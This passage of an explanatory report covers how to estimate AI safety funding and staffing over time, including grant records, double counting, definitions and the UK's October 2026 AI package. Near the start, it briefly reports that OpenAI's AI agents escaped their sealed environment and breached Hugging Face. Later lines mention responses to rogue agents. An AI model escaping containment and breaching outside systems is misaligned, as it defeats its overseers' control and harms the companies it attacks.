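# Estimating AI Safety Funding and Headcount Over Time

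## What a count of AI safety money and staff tries to measure

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Private foundations, governments and the companies that build the systems fund it. No statistical office adds up what they spend or how many people they employ, so the available figures come from individual researchers, grant databases, government announcements and guesses. The figures differ partly because people define the field differently. The narrow definition covers only work meant to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, where existential risk means the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The broad definition adds robustness, security, misuse prevention, fairness, ethics and related policy.

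A total is mainly useful for showing whether resources for AI safety rose after an alarming event and whether they later fell. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of the sealed environment in which the company was running them and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Coefficient Giving, by far the largest private funder in the field, committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Both amounts come from its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written by the person who leads the grantmaking. The post does not attribute the increase to the breach. It cites forecasts that transformative AI will arrive sooner, quicker approval of grants and the prospect of new donors. One month's figure, without the months before and after it, cannot separate these explanations.

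Measuring whether AI safety funding or staffing has grown requires a series compiled the same way every year. It must cover the same funders or organisations, apply the same counting rules and adjust amounts of money for inflation. Most published figures are single snapshots, and comparing two that were counted differently can show growth that did not happen. Coefficient Giving puts its own AI safety commitments at $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, a rise of 109 per cent. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, gives $409 million for the same funder in 2025 because it adds together two of Coefficient's funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. Comparing Coefficient's 2024 figure with Manifund's 2025 figure gives a rise of 143 per cent, which is larger only because the two sources count different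 funds.

Totals for past years can also change. Over two weeks in the autumn of 2026, Manifund saw the 2025 total for one of those two funds drop from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. A single funder's record can also show the wrong trend. The Long-Term Future Fund, known for small grants to individuals, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. The largest funder doubled its commitments in 2025, so an estimate based only on the Long-Term Future Fund would have wrongly shown a collapse in funding that year.

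### Three streams of money

Philanthropy is the best documented of the three streams. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, so older estimates use that name. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of its money from a Facebook fortune, and it has directed about $7 billion since 2014 across all its causes, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 to distribute Jaan Tallinn's money on the advice of part-time recommenders, and Moskovitz became a second funder in 2026. Neither organisation gives only to AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations that SFF recommended in 2025 by main purpose and puts AI's share at 86 per cent of about $34 million, so an estimate needs to deduct the rest before adding SFF's money to a total.

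Governments fund AI safety mainly through specialised bodies. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The most useful evidence of their funding is a line item, a separately named amount in a government's budget, but a body inside a larger department may not have one.

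The remaining money is spent inside frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models and employ their own safety researchers. Outsiders mostly have to guess how much this work costs. An early attempt, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), used conversations to estimate how much of their time individual researchers gave to safety, then multiplied that by an assumed $300,000 per researcher for pay, overheads and computing.

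Double counting can occur when money passes from one funding stream to another. The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences are among the other backers. An analyst who records the whole fund as British government spending, and also records OpenAI's contribution as company spending, counts that $7.5 million twice.

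Regranting, in which one funder gives money to another that then makes its own grants, can also cause double counting within philanthropy. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and by November 2026 BlueDot had made $9.15 million in grants. Adding the two amounts may count some dollars twice, but outsiders can't tell how many because BlueDot has other backers.

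Some support is given in kind, as computing time, model credits or staff rather than cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund mentions the pledge but leaves it out of its table of funders. Spread evenly, the pledge would come to $50 million a year, more than SFF gave in 2025. An analyst has to decide once whether to include it and then keep to that decision.

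### Commitments, payments, spending and people

"Funding" can mean three different amounts. A commitment is money a funder has promised to a recipient, often for several years and sometimes with conditions. A disbursement is money the funder has paid. Expenditure is money the recipient has spent on staff, computing and other costs. Staff are counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time for a year, or part-time work that adds up to the same amount.

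A hypothetical grant shows how much these measures can differ. In December 2024, a foundation promises a laboratory $240,000 to employ one researcher for two years. It pays half in January 2025 and half in January 2026. The laboratory takes six months to find someone, so the researcher starts in July 2025 and costs $10,000 a month until the end of June 2027.

| Year | Commitment | Disbursement | Expenditure | FTE |
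|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $240,000 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| 2025 | $0 | $120,000 | $60,000 | 0.5 |
| 2026 | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 | 1 |
| 2027 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | 0.5 |

Every column of dollars is correct and adds up to $240,000, but the grant's contribution in 2025 is $0, $120,000 or $60,000, depending on the column. Someone looking for the effect of a hypothetical alarming event in the autumn of 2024 would see a burst of commitments followed by three years of nothing, which looks like a funder losing interest. The expenditure column shows the researcher's work building to a peak in 2026. A field financed by multi-year grants will produce the same illusion on a large scale whenever several big awards fall in the same year.

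Real accounts show an equally wide gap between money promised and money paid. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved grant agreements worth over $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. Manifund, which cites the trade publication Inside Philanthropy for these figures, adds that the foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year refers to approved agreements and not to cash. Recipients also tend to announce commitments. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments for 2025. That figure describes its fundraising but doesn't show what it spent that year, and adding it to the funders' totals would count the same money twice.

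Headcount is a check on funding figures, because pledged money produces no research until someone is hired. It also corrects for differences in pay. Around 2016, several researchers left nonprofits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AI Impacts observed that a lightly funded researcher who made such a move could cost roughly ten times as much afterwards, so spending on the field jumped without a change in the number of people in it.

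FTE figures need estimating too, however. Coefficient Giving has 217 staff, of whom 119 work on grants, and 43 of those are on AI teams. Manifund added a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff to reach 75 FTE for AI safety. The FTE column of that table, which adds up to 140, counts people who work on giving money away, so it doesn't measure the size of the research field.

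### "Panic and neglect"

In public health, "panic and neglect" describes funding that rises during an outbreak and falls when news coverage fades. The usual source for the phrase is *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, a panel the World Bank had set up six months earlier. The panel wrote that governments spend heavily on a serious outbreak, then stop paying for preparedness "when the news headlines move on". Later writers often credit the phrase to the World Bank itself, reasonably, since the Bank ran the panel's secretariat. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, had already described a cycle of "panic, neglect, panic, neglect", as the panel's chair, Peter Sands, recorded in the World Bank's *Financing pandemic preparedness* before the report came out. Kim repeated the point at the launch, according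 to the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017).

Applied to money, the phrase means that funding rose and later fell. A person could believe in the rise but doubt the fall. Testing both takes figures from before, during and well after the event.

People who count spending on pandemic preparedness have long faced many of the same difficulties as those who count AI safety spending. Sands writes in the preface to the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness report that "the mark of success is that nothing happens", which makes the spending hard to defend in quiet years. The same would be true of successful AI safety work. In both fields it is also hard to decide what to count, because some work serves more than one purpose. A diagnostic laboratory helps a country prepare for a pandemic and also deals with everyday infections,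 much as research on making models robust can both reduce a catastrophic risk and improve a commercial product.

Money spent responding to an emergency is also easily mistaken for money spent preparing for one. COVID-19 brought a large increase in health spending, most of it for the emergency. Similarly, an AI company that pays engineers to contain a breach is spending on safety in some sense, but not on the research that would prevent the next breach.

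AI safety lacks the long yearly funding record that pandemic preparedness has. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington has estimated international aid for preparedness for every year from 1990 to 2021. Its researchers, writing in Think Global Health, put the total at $6.5 billion, less than 1 percent of health aid in that period. The series leaves out what countries spend on their own preparedness, but it gives people a common set of numbers for debating rises and falls.

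The comparison is weaker on why funding falls. In the 2017 account, funding falls because attention does. AI safety philanthropy could shrink even if concern stayed high, because so much of the donors' wealth may depend on AI companies. TNW describes a projected wave of new giving, roughly $40 billion a year for American philanthropy as a whole, that depends on the value of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of two existing donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, is exposed too. Chen also asked several people with knowledge of the field how likely AI companies were to lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One of them passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent and would have guessed higher. These are guesses, but a fall in giving after a market crash would look the same as neglect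 in a table of yearly totals, and telling them apart would take evidence about the donors' finances as well as their grants.

### The size of the field at three dates

The field was tiny around 2015. AI Impacts estimated spending of $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did nearly all the work in 2014. The estimates use the narrow definition, count money in the year the work took place where possible, and include a rough allowance for companies.

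For 2024, Coefficient Giving's $168 million and the $41 million SFF reports add up to a little over $200 million promised or given. This total includes some SFF money for other causes and excludes money from governments and company budgets.

Manifund's estimates of what thirteen funders will give in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The estimates don't all measure the same thing. The $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is a ceiling that also covers its other causes. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was a target on a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. For BlueDot, Manifund scaled ten months of actual grants up to a full year. Manifund also warns that some money is counted more than once, but thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture.

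The last of these totals is more than 500 times the 2015 figure, but that ratio is too unreliable to quote because the 2015 figure is estimated spending and the latest is mostly commitments and planned spending. That mismatch can't explain the whole rise from $3 million to nearly $2 billion, so funding did grow over the decade. For the shorter period, the safest comparison is between one funder's own figures for different years. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects over $1 billion in 2026, which would be a sixfold rise in two years. Its grantmakers' recent recommendations include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI systems. Much of that money will pay for work in 2027 and later.

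## Deciding what counts as AI safety

An estimator first has to decide which work counts as AI safety. This choice can change the total several-fold. For example, one analyst could fairly count £120 million of the AI spending that the UK government announced in October 2026 as AI safety, while another could fairly count £415 million. Estimators have mostly used four kinds of rule. They count people who say they work on AI safety, work that aims to reduce risks from AI, research on certain topics, or whatever the funder has labelled as safety.

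### Four ways to draw the boundary

The 2017 count in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* included projects that described themselves as AI safety work, plus others that people in the field pointed out. If an organisation also did other work, the count included only part of its spending, based on its mix of projects. For example, an institute spending $1 million on ten similar projects, three of them about AI safety, would have added $300,000. This method is quick when one person can know most of the field, and in 2016 only a little over fifty organisations had AI safety programmes.

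Self-identification misses people who do relevant work under another name. The 2017 count left out researchers who worked on verification (checking that a system meets its specification), auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety, as well as people working on near-term AI policy. Self-identification also includes work that few outsiders would recognise as AI safety. The chart of expected spending in 2017 included $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, when expected spending for the whole field was $10.5 million. And if the label starts to attract money, more people will adopt it, and the count will rise even if nobody changes what they do.

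A purpose rule classifies work by its aim. The narrow definition of AI safety is one such rule. It includes a grant to study whether an AI system could deceive its developers but excludes one to study AI's effect on wages, even if both go to the same university department. Campaigning, lobbying and training courses also count if they aim to reduce the same risk as laboratory research, so it helps to record the type of work separately. Applying the rule is laborious because somebody has to read every grant and judge its aim, and a short description may not make the aim clear. Analysts often save time by starting with funders known to worry about catastrophic risk, but their totals then leave out the same research when it is funded by an ordinary science agency.

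Topic rules suit research papers, which are too numerous to sort by hand. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes statistics on AI research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that there was no authoritative definition of AI safety research, so the team wrote one with CSET's subject experts. CSET staff used the definition to label articles as safety research or not, and revised it over several rounds. ETO then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones.

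With this classifier, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. Safety research grew by 312 per cent over the period but still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, gave the same share and nearly the same growth for 2017 to 2022. ETO acknowledges that the classifier sometimes mislabels articles as safety research. The count also omits articles published only in Chinese and research that companies do not publish.

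ETO's figures use the broad definition. The articles cluster around subjects such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting a model by tampering with its training data). Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that "AI safety" had recently come to include matters such as bias, which annoyed some people in the field while others approved, and that the Georgetown researchers had chosen the wider meaning.

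ETO has since moved its window to 2019–2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author, up 66 per cent over the period, and 6,772 with a Chinese author, up 365 per cent. The American articles are 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The difference between this figure and the earlier 45,000 does not measure a year's growth, because the two windows share five years and, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new edition also uses better data on authors' employers and a different classification of research fields.

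The results are very different when a classifier separates safety from ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at a group of mainstream research venues and three ethics venues. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025. The 2025 share is three times ETO's, but ETO covers all English-language AI literature and its overall share stops at 2023. Ethics papers rose more slowly, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total.

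The definition of AI safety affects the field's measured growth rate as well as its size. The number of safety papers alone grew 38-fold in five years, while the number of safety and ethics papers together grew sevenfold, from 352 to 2,495, assuming that no paper belongs to both groups. An estimator therefore can't convert a narrow series into a broad one by multiplying every year by the same number.

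Some papers belong to both groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) started from 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. It scored each remaining paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Of 6,442 papers, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. Counting all of them, rather than only the purely safety papers, more than doubles the total. Keyword matching takes little effort and anyone can check it, but it depends on vocabulary, and a paper can score 1 because its author prefers one community's words to another's.

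These paper counts don't measure funding. Multiplying them by an average cost per paper would introduce a new guess, because one paper may take a few months of a doctoral student's time and another may involve a large computing bill. The counts are more useful as an independent check on whether published research grows along with reported funding.

The easiest method is to accept the funder's label, because the estimator only has to copy a heading and the amount beneath it. But the funder may put other causes under that heading or pay for relevant work under a different one, and the British package contains examples of both.

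### The UK package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, published a list of AI spending plans in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The table adds up the amounts in that list. The first four items are under the heading "AI Security".

| Item | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | £120m |
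| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £285m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | £345m |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | £415m |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | £475m |
| Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme | £60m | £535m |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | £565m |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | £588m |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | £606m |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15m | £621m |

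EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) points out that the government didn't publish the last total. The total leaves out £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs, which has no stated end date, and a new cyber security centre in Manchester, which has no stated cost.

The £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which is on top of its existing budget, is the strongest candidate for a narrow count because the institute tests new AI systems and studies their risks. But it also works on fraud and other crimes that fall well short of catastrophe, so £120 million is an upper limit for the narrow figure. Nobody outside the institute can tell how much lower the true amount is.

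The biosecurity initiative is harder to place because it mostly uses AI as a tool rather than treating it as the danger. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes the £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, whose mission is to strengthen biosecurity "by harnessing frontier AI". Its first projects are earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will research threats that AI makes worse, along with many that have nothing to do with AI. The other £65 million goes to pandemic preparedness, through disease surveillance and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens, so someone tracking pandemic budgets would count it too.

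The two cyber programmes raise much the same question. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend British networks, and the vulnerability centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure. Both respond partly to attackers who also have AI, so they fit the broad definition as misuse prevention, but neither makes an advanced AI system itself less dangerous.

On this reading, the narrow figure is at most £120 million. The broad figure is £350 million, which is the "AI Security" heading minus £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures. Including that £65 million gives £415 million. The £621 million total includes chip design and help for local businesses, so it doesn't measure AI safety under any definition.

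The heading also leaves out some relevant spending. HM Treasury lists the £60 million procurement scheme as support for British industry, but part of the money will buy work on "AI security, assurance and safe adoption", where assurance means checking that an AI system is fit to use. The government gave no separate amount for this work, so even a careful broad estimate will miss some money.

The autumn package soon grew to over £700 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade body. Most of the increase comes from the addition of a £60 million Pathfinder Fund for work across government and a rise in procurement funding from £60 million to £80 million. The "AI Security" items stayed at £415 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another Budget item, missing from techUK's summary, of £40 million for a National Agentic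 Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. If responding to such incidents counts as reducing catastrophic risk, the narrow ceiling rises to £160 million. Professional Security also lists £154 million for cyber defences, but this may include the £130 million for the two cyber programmes in the table, so an estimator should check before adding it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity lab up to £200 million between them. According to EconoTimes, this support consists of model credits, computing, access and technical help, so it doesn't belong in a total of government cash. The French news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, described the plans as funding for AI "safety", where the ministry had written "security". An estimator working from headlines could therefore count the entire package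 as AI safety.

### Work with more than one use

The same difficulty applies to research inside AI companies. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It might one day reveal that a model is deceiving its users, and it can also help engineers fix a faulty product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the technique, which later made chatbots useful enough to sell. A company would pay for much of this work even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

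Some people in the field even suspect that this kind of research raises the risk, because it makes powerful systems more useful and so speeds up their spread. A funding estimate can't settle that dispute, but it measures effort directed at a problem, so people who think the effort is misguided can still use it. The estimator needs evidence of the work's aim from when the money was awarded, such as a grant agreement or a team's published agenda. Work with a documented aim of reducing catastrophic risk can go in the narrow figure, while dual-use work without such evidence belongs only in the broad one.

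University research poses a larger problem because there is so much of it. Many academics study how to make models robust, transparent, or able to learn by trial and error without causing damage. Few of them have catastrophic risk in mind, but their results may still help reduce it. Some people therefore argue that estimators should count a fraction of all such work. They claim academia is so big that, even after a heavy discount, it contributes about as much to AI safety as the specialist funders linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's early money.

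The calculation multiplies the cost of related research by the share of it that counts as AI safety. As an invented example, suppose that universities spend $1 billion a year on related research and specialist funders spend $100 million. If 10 per cent of the university research counts, academia contributes as much as the specialists. If 1 per cent counts, it contributes a tenth as much, and if 30 per cent counts, three times as much. The conclusion depends on the share chosen, which is a guess. Published estimates of the academic contribution in 2023 have the same problem, ranging from about $220,000, counting only academics within effective altruism, to $64 million.

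There is also some double counting here, since specialist funders pay for many of the academic groups that work on AI safety. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on a safety research programme over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Coefficient Giving.

Counting only specialist funders leaves out some relevant academic research. But if the total includes a guessed percentage of all academic research, that one guess can outweigh every recorded grant, which makes the total a poor measurement. It would be better to list academic research separately and include a project in the narrow figure only if it states a relevant aim. Anyone who still wants to count a percentage could draw a random sample of papers, ask several reviewers how relevant each one is, and publish the range of their answers.

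Investment in AI companies is easier to exclude. Anthropic describes itself as a safety-focused company and had raised over $7 billion by early 2025, but its investors bought shares in the hope of a return, and it uses its capital mainly to build and sell AI models. An estimate should include only what the company spends on safety staff and the computing they use. Adding the investment would count that spending twice and include billions of dollars unrelated to safety.

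### When the label changes

A funder can also change the name it uses while most of the work continues. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A few months later, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A search for "AI safety" in government budgets might miss both institutes after these changes, making it look as though the two governments had stopped funding the subject.

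The British institute seems to have kept much of its old work under the new name, since it still tests the most powerful models before their release. DSIT (2025), the department that runs it, called the change a "reset", and GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* treated it as a real change of direction. The statement to UK Parliament said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office. The work on weapons and cyber-attacks still fits the narrow definition because these can lead to catastrophes, while the criminal misuse team belongs in the broad one.

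An estimator should therefore track the organisation through its name changes and assess its work separately. If the criminal misuse team grew to a third of the staff, the narrow share of the institute's budget should fall, even if the institute's name and total budget stayed the same. Conversely, if a university renamed its existing computer security group an AI safety centre, a count based on labels would show new funding when there was none.

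### Publishing two figures

An estimator should publish a narrow and a broad figure side by side, and fix both definitions before collecting any data. For the October list, those figures would be "up to £120 million" and £350 million. The estimator should also publish the items behind each figure, so that a reader who disagrees about counting the Cyber Shield can subtract £60 million without redoing the estimate.

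Freezing a definition means writing down the decision on each hard case as well as the general wording. If interpretability research without a stated safety aim counts only under the broad definition in 2024, it has to be counted the same way in 2026, even if opinion in the field has changed. An estimator who uses a classifier has to keep the same model, instructions and collection of papers, because changing any of them can alter the count. When new kinds of work appear that nobody foresaw, the estimator should classify them by the written definition and record the reason.

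If a definition turns out to be so bad that keeping it would be worse than changing it, the estimator should recount every earlier year under the new definition. If the old records are too thin for that, counting at least one year under both definitions will show how much of the next rise or fall comes from the change in definition.

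## Counting philanthropic grants

Once the definition is fixed, an estimator can total philanthropic giving by listing the funders, downloading their grant records, deciding whether each grant fits the definition, removing money that one funder passed to another, and adding up the rest by year. But the records are late, incomplete and overlapping, and careful people have put the same funder's giving in the same year at figures as different as $63.6 million and $168 million.

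A complete list of funders is hard to compile. Manifund's table covers thirteen funders and leaves out twelve other programmes that it mentions. One of those twelve, the Future of Life Institute, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, more than Manifund gave. General-purpose foundations are easier to miss. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries. Packard put the first grant under "Special Initiatives" and the second under a heading about democracy and rights, so a search of its headings for AI would find neither. A grant of this size hardly affects the total, but nobody knows how many there are.

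Classifying the grants takes longest, and the largest ones deserve most of the attention. Up to 2023, the average AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was $1.67 million, while the median was $257,000. The largest grants have grown since. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a November 2025 grant of $36,566,000 to Redwood Research. Misclassifying that one grant would distort the funding total as much as misclassifying about 140 grants of the earlier median size.

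For smaller grants, the funder's categories are a poor substitute for reading the descriptions. Open Philanthropy had a category called "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but it put a $22,450 grant for AI Safety Hungary's "AI Safety Capacity Building" under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" and a $78,000 grant for a workshop on AI research and governance under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Filtering by the AI category misses both grants.

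Coefficient has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the companies. Manifund reports that these investments may reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The cash goes to the companies, but the recipient of the grant is a malaria charity, so an estimator who sorts by recipient would file the money under global health, even after reading every entry.

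### Late and missing grants

Coefficient Giving's public database gives the recipient, amount and date of each grant, and it matters more than all the other records together. It also runs months behind, which can make giving look as if it is falling when it is not. In the autumn of 2026, the two funds that Manifund counts as AI safety listed 88 grants for the year, worth $287 million, or about $344 million when scaled to a full year. The same two funds show $409 million for 2025. Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone, and at least three large grants it had announced were missing from the database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for Redwood, and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into the field.

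The delay has affected earlier counts too. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) made a new count of grants connected with effective altruism, and a reader commented that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco had tried to correct for late records from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, by doubling the figure for the first half of 2025, which produced an apparent drop. Another comment pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than the doubled figure.

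The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes all its recommendations from a round together. Applications for its main 2026 round closed in April and the list came out on 30 September, with amounts for each organisation. These are recommendations, so they can still change. SFF first announced $64.58 million, then cut the total to $63.13 million within about two weeks, having withdrawn at least one grant. The list also includes little detail on how each organisation will use the money, which is a problem when an organisation works on several causes.

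Small grants to individuals are the hardest to track. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), says the fund has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017. The public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, so about one grant in seven is missing. EA Funds says the LTFF's successor will leave some grants out of the database when the work needs privacy and report them only in totals. The LTFF probably did the same. Grants can also take months to appear in the database. Seven grants from the first quarter of 2026 were added in the second half of October, raising the database's total for the year from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. A separate chart on EA Funds' website already showed $1.52 million.

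Donations and project proposals on Manifund's platform are public from the start. However, its 2025 total of $5.9 million comes from data for the whole platform and may include projects unrelated to AI safety. The dates also need checking, because Manifund's page of grants by regrantors, people who each have a budget to give away, includes grants from February, April and May 2026 in lists headed "Top grants in 2025".

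Longview Philanthropy releases totals without a list of the grants behind them, and most of the gifts come from donors it advises. One of its funds, the Frontier AI Fund, reported supporting 18 organisations in its first nine months. So an outsider can't classify Longview's grants individually or check whether a donor it advised has also reported the same gift.

US tax returns can fill some of these gaps. A private foundation has to list the grants it paid during the year, so its return can be used to check how much it actually paid. Returns for a calendar year are due the following May, or November with an extension, so a full set for 2025 can't exist before the end of 2026. The returns are also incomplete. Public charities can withhold their donors' names. A gift from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, appears on that charity's return without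 the donor's name. Foundations based abroad, such as the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, usually don't file at all.

Recipients sometimes publish details of donations that funders don't. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more with the donor's name and, nearly always, a month and an amount. It names Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, as the source of $600,000 from a donor-advised fund in January 2025, a link that would not have appeared on a tax return. The 2025 donations with listed amounts total just under $10 million, of which about $585,000, or 6 per cent, came from donors missing from Manifund's table. One organisation is too few to generalise from, but repeating this comparison for the twenty largest recipients would give a fair idea of how much a count of funders misses.

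The Epoch page can also be used to check Coefficient's figures. Its entries from Coefficient between June 2022 and July 2026 sum to $25.1 million, which fits Coefficient's description of its new $68 million award as more than double the previous four years of support. The page lists only $22.7 million for October 2026, a third of the award, presumably because the rest will arrive over the remaining two years. Adding that $22.7 million to the $68 million would count the same money twice.

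An estimator can start from Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August 2026, rather than collect the data by hand. Trace tracked $2.8 billion at its launch and $3.5 billion by 1 November. That increase combines new grants with old ones that the compilers had only just added, so it doesn't measure growth in giving. Manifund warns that an AI system assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders who don't report are guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, Trace has individual grants for only 9 per cent of the estimated total.

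### Money that passes through two funders

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) $3.1 million. The LTFF made grants worth $6.67 million that year, of which about $4.3 million went to AI safety. Open Philanthropy's own AI safety grants came to about $46 million. Adding the two AI safety figures gives about $50.3 million.

If the $46 million includes the $3.1 million grant to the LTFF, and the LTFF spent that grant within the year, the same money appears twice, once as a grant to the LTFF and once as grants from it. The correct total is then $47.2 million. The simplest correction is to delete the $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy's row and keep the LTFF's row unchanged, because the LTFF's records show what the money paid for. Deleting only the roughly $2 million that the LTFF spent on AI would leave in $1.1 million that went to other causes.

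But Open Philanthropy may have filed the $3.1 million under a heading other than AI. In that case the $46 million never included it, the $50.3 million total was correct, and subtracting the transfer makes it too low. The estimator therefore has to find the transfer in the first funder's list before subtracting it.

Grants with several donors need more care to avoid double counting. An earlier count deleted every GiveWell grant that named Open Philanthropy as a donor. Jacco thought this removed too much because other donors had partly funded many of those grants, so Jacco's recount removed the overlap from Open Philanthropy's data instead.

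A funder and its adviser can also both publish the same grants. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund Coefficient, has its own list. *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* includes $1.7 million to the University of Maryland and $863,000 to Princeton University in the autumn of 2024, both for tests of what AI systems can do. Adding this list to Coefficient's would double-count most of the money from the field's largest source. Using only Good Ventures' list would undercount, because Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that other donors supplied over $200 million of what it directed in 2025, across all causes.

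The measurable overlaps among the bulletin's funders are small. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, which is 30 per cent of Manifund's row but 0.3 per cent of the whole table. The risk of double counting is greater for 2026. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of SFF's main round, and if Coefficient's expected $1 billion includes any of that money, the table counts it twice. Lightcone Commons, a new programme, expects to give about $45 million in its first round. Several donors fund projects through it on the advice of part-time evaluators. They include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF, which is spending most of its last $2.8 million there.

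Counting from the recipients' side avoids much of this double counting. The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 count, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, used the budgets of organisations doing the work. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded one research centre through the Future of Life Institute, and the count listed it once, as a project of the Future of Humanity Institute. This was manageable with about fifty organisations, but Trace already had more than 1,800 recipients at its launch, so most estimators now count from the funders' side and accept the overlaps.

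### The published totals

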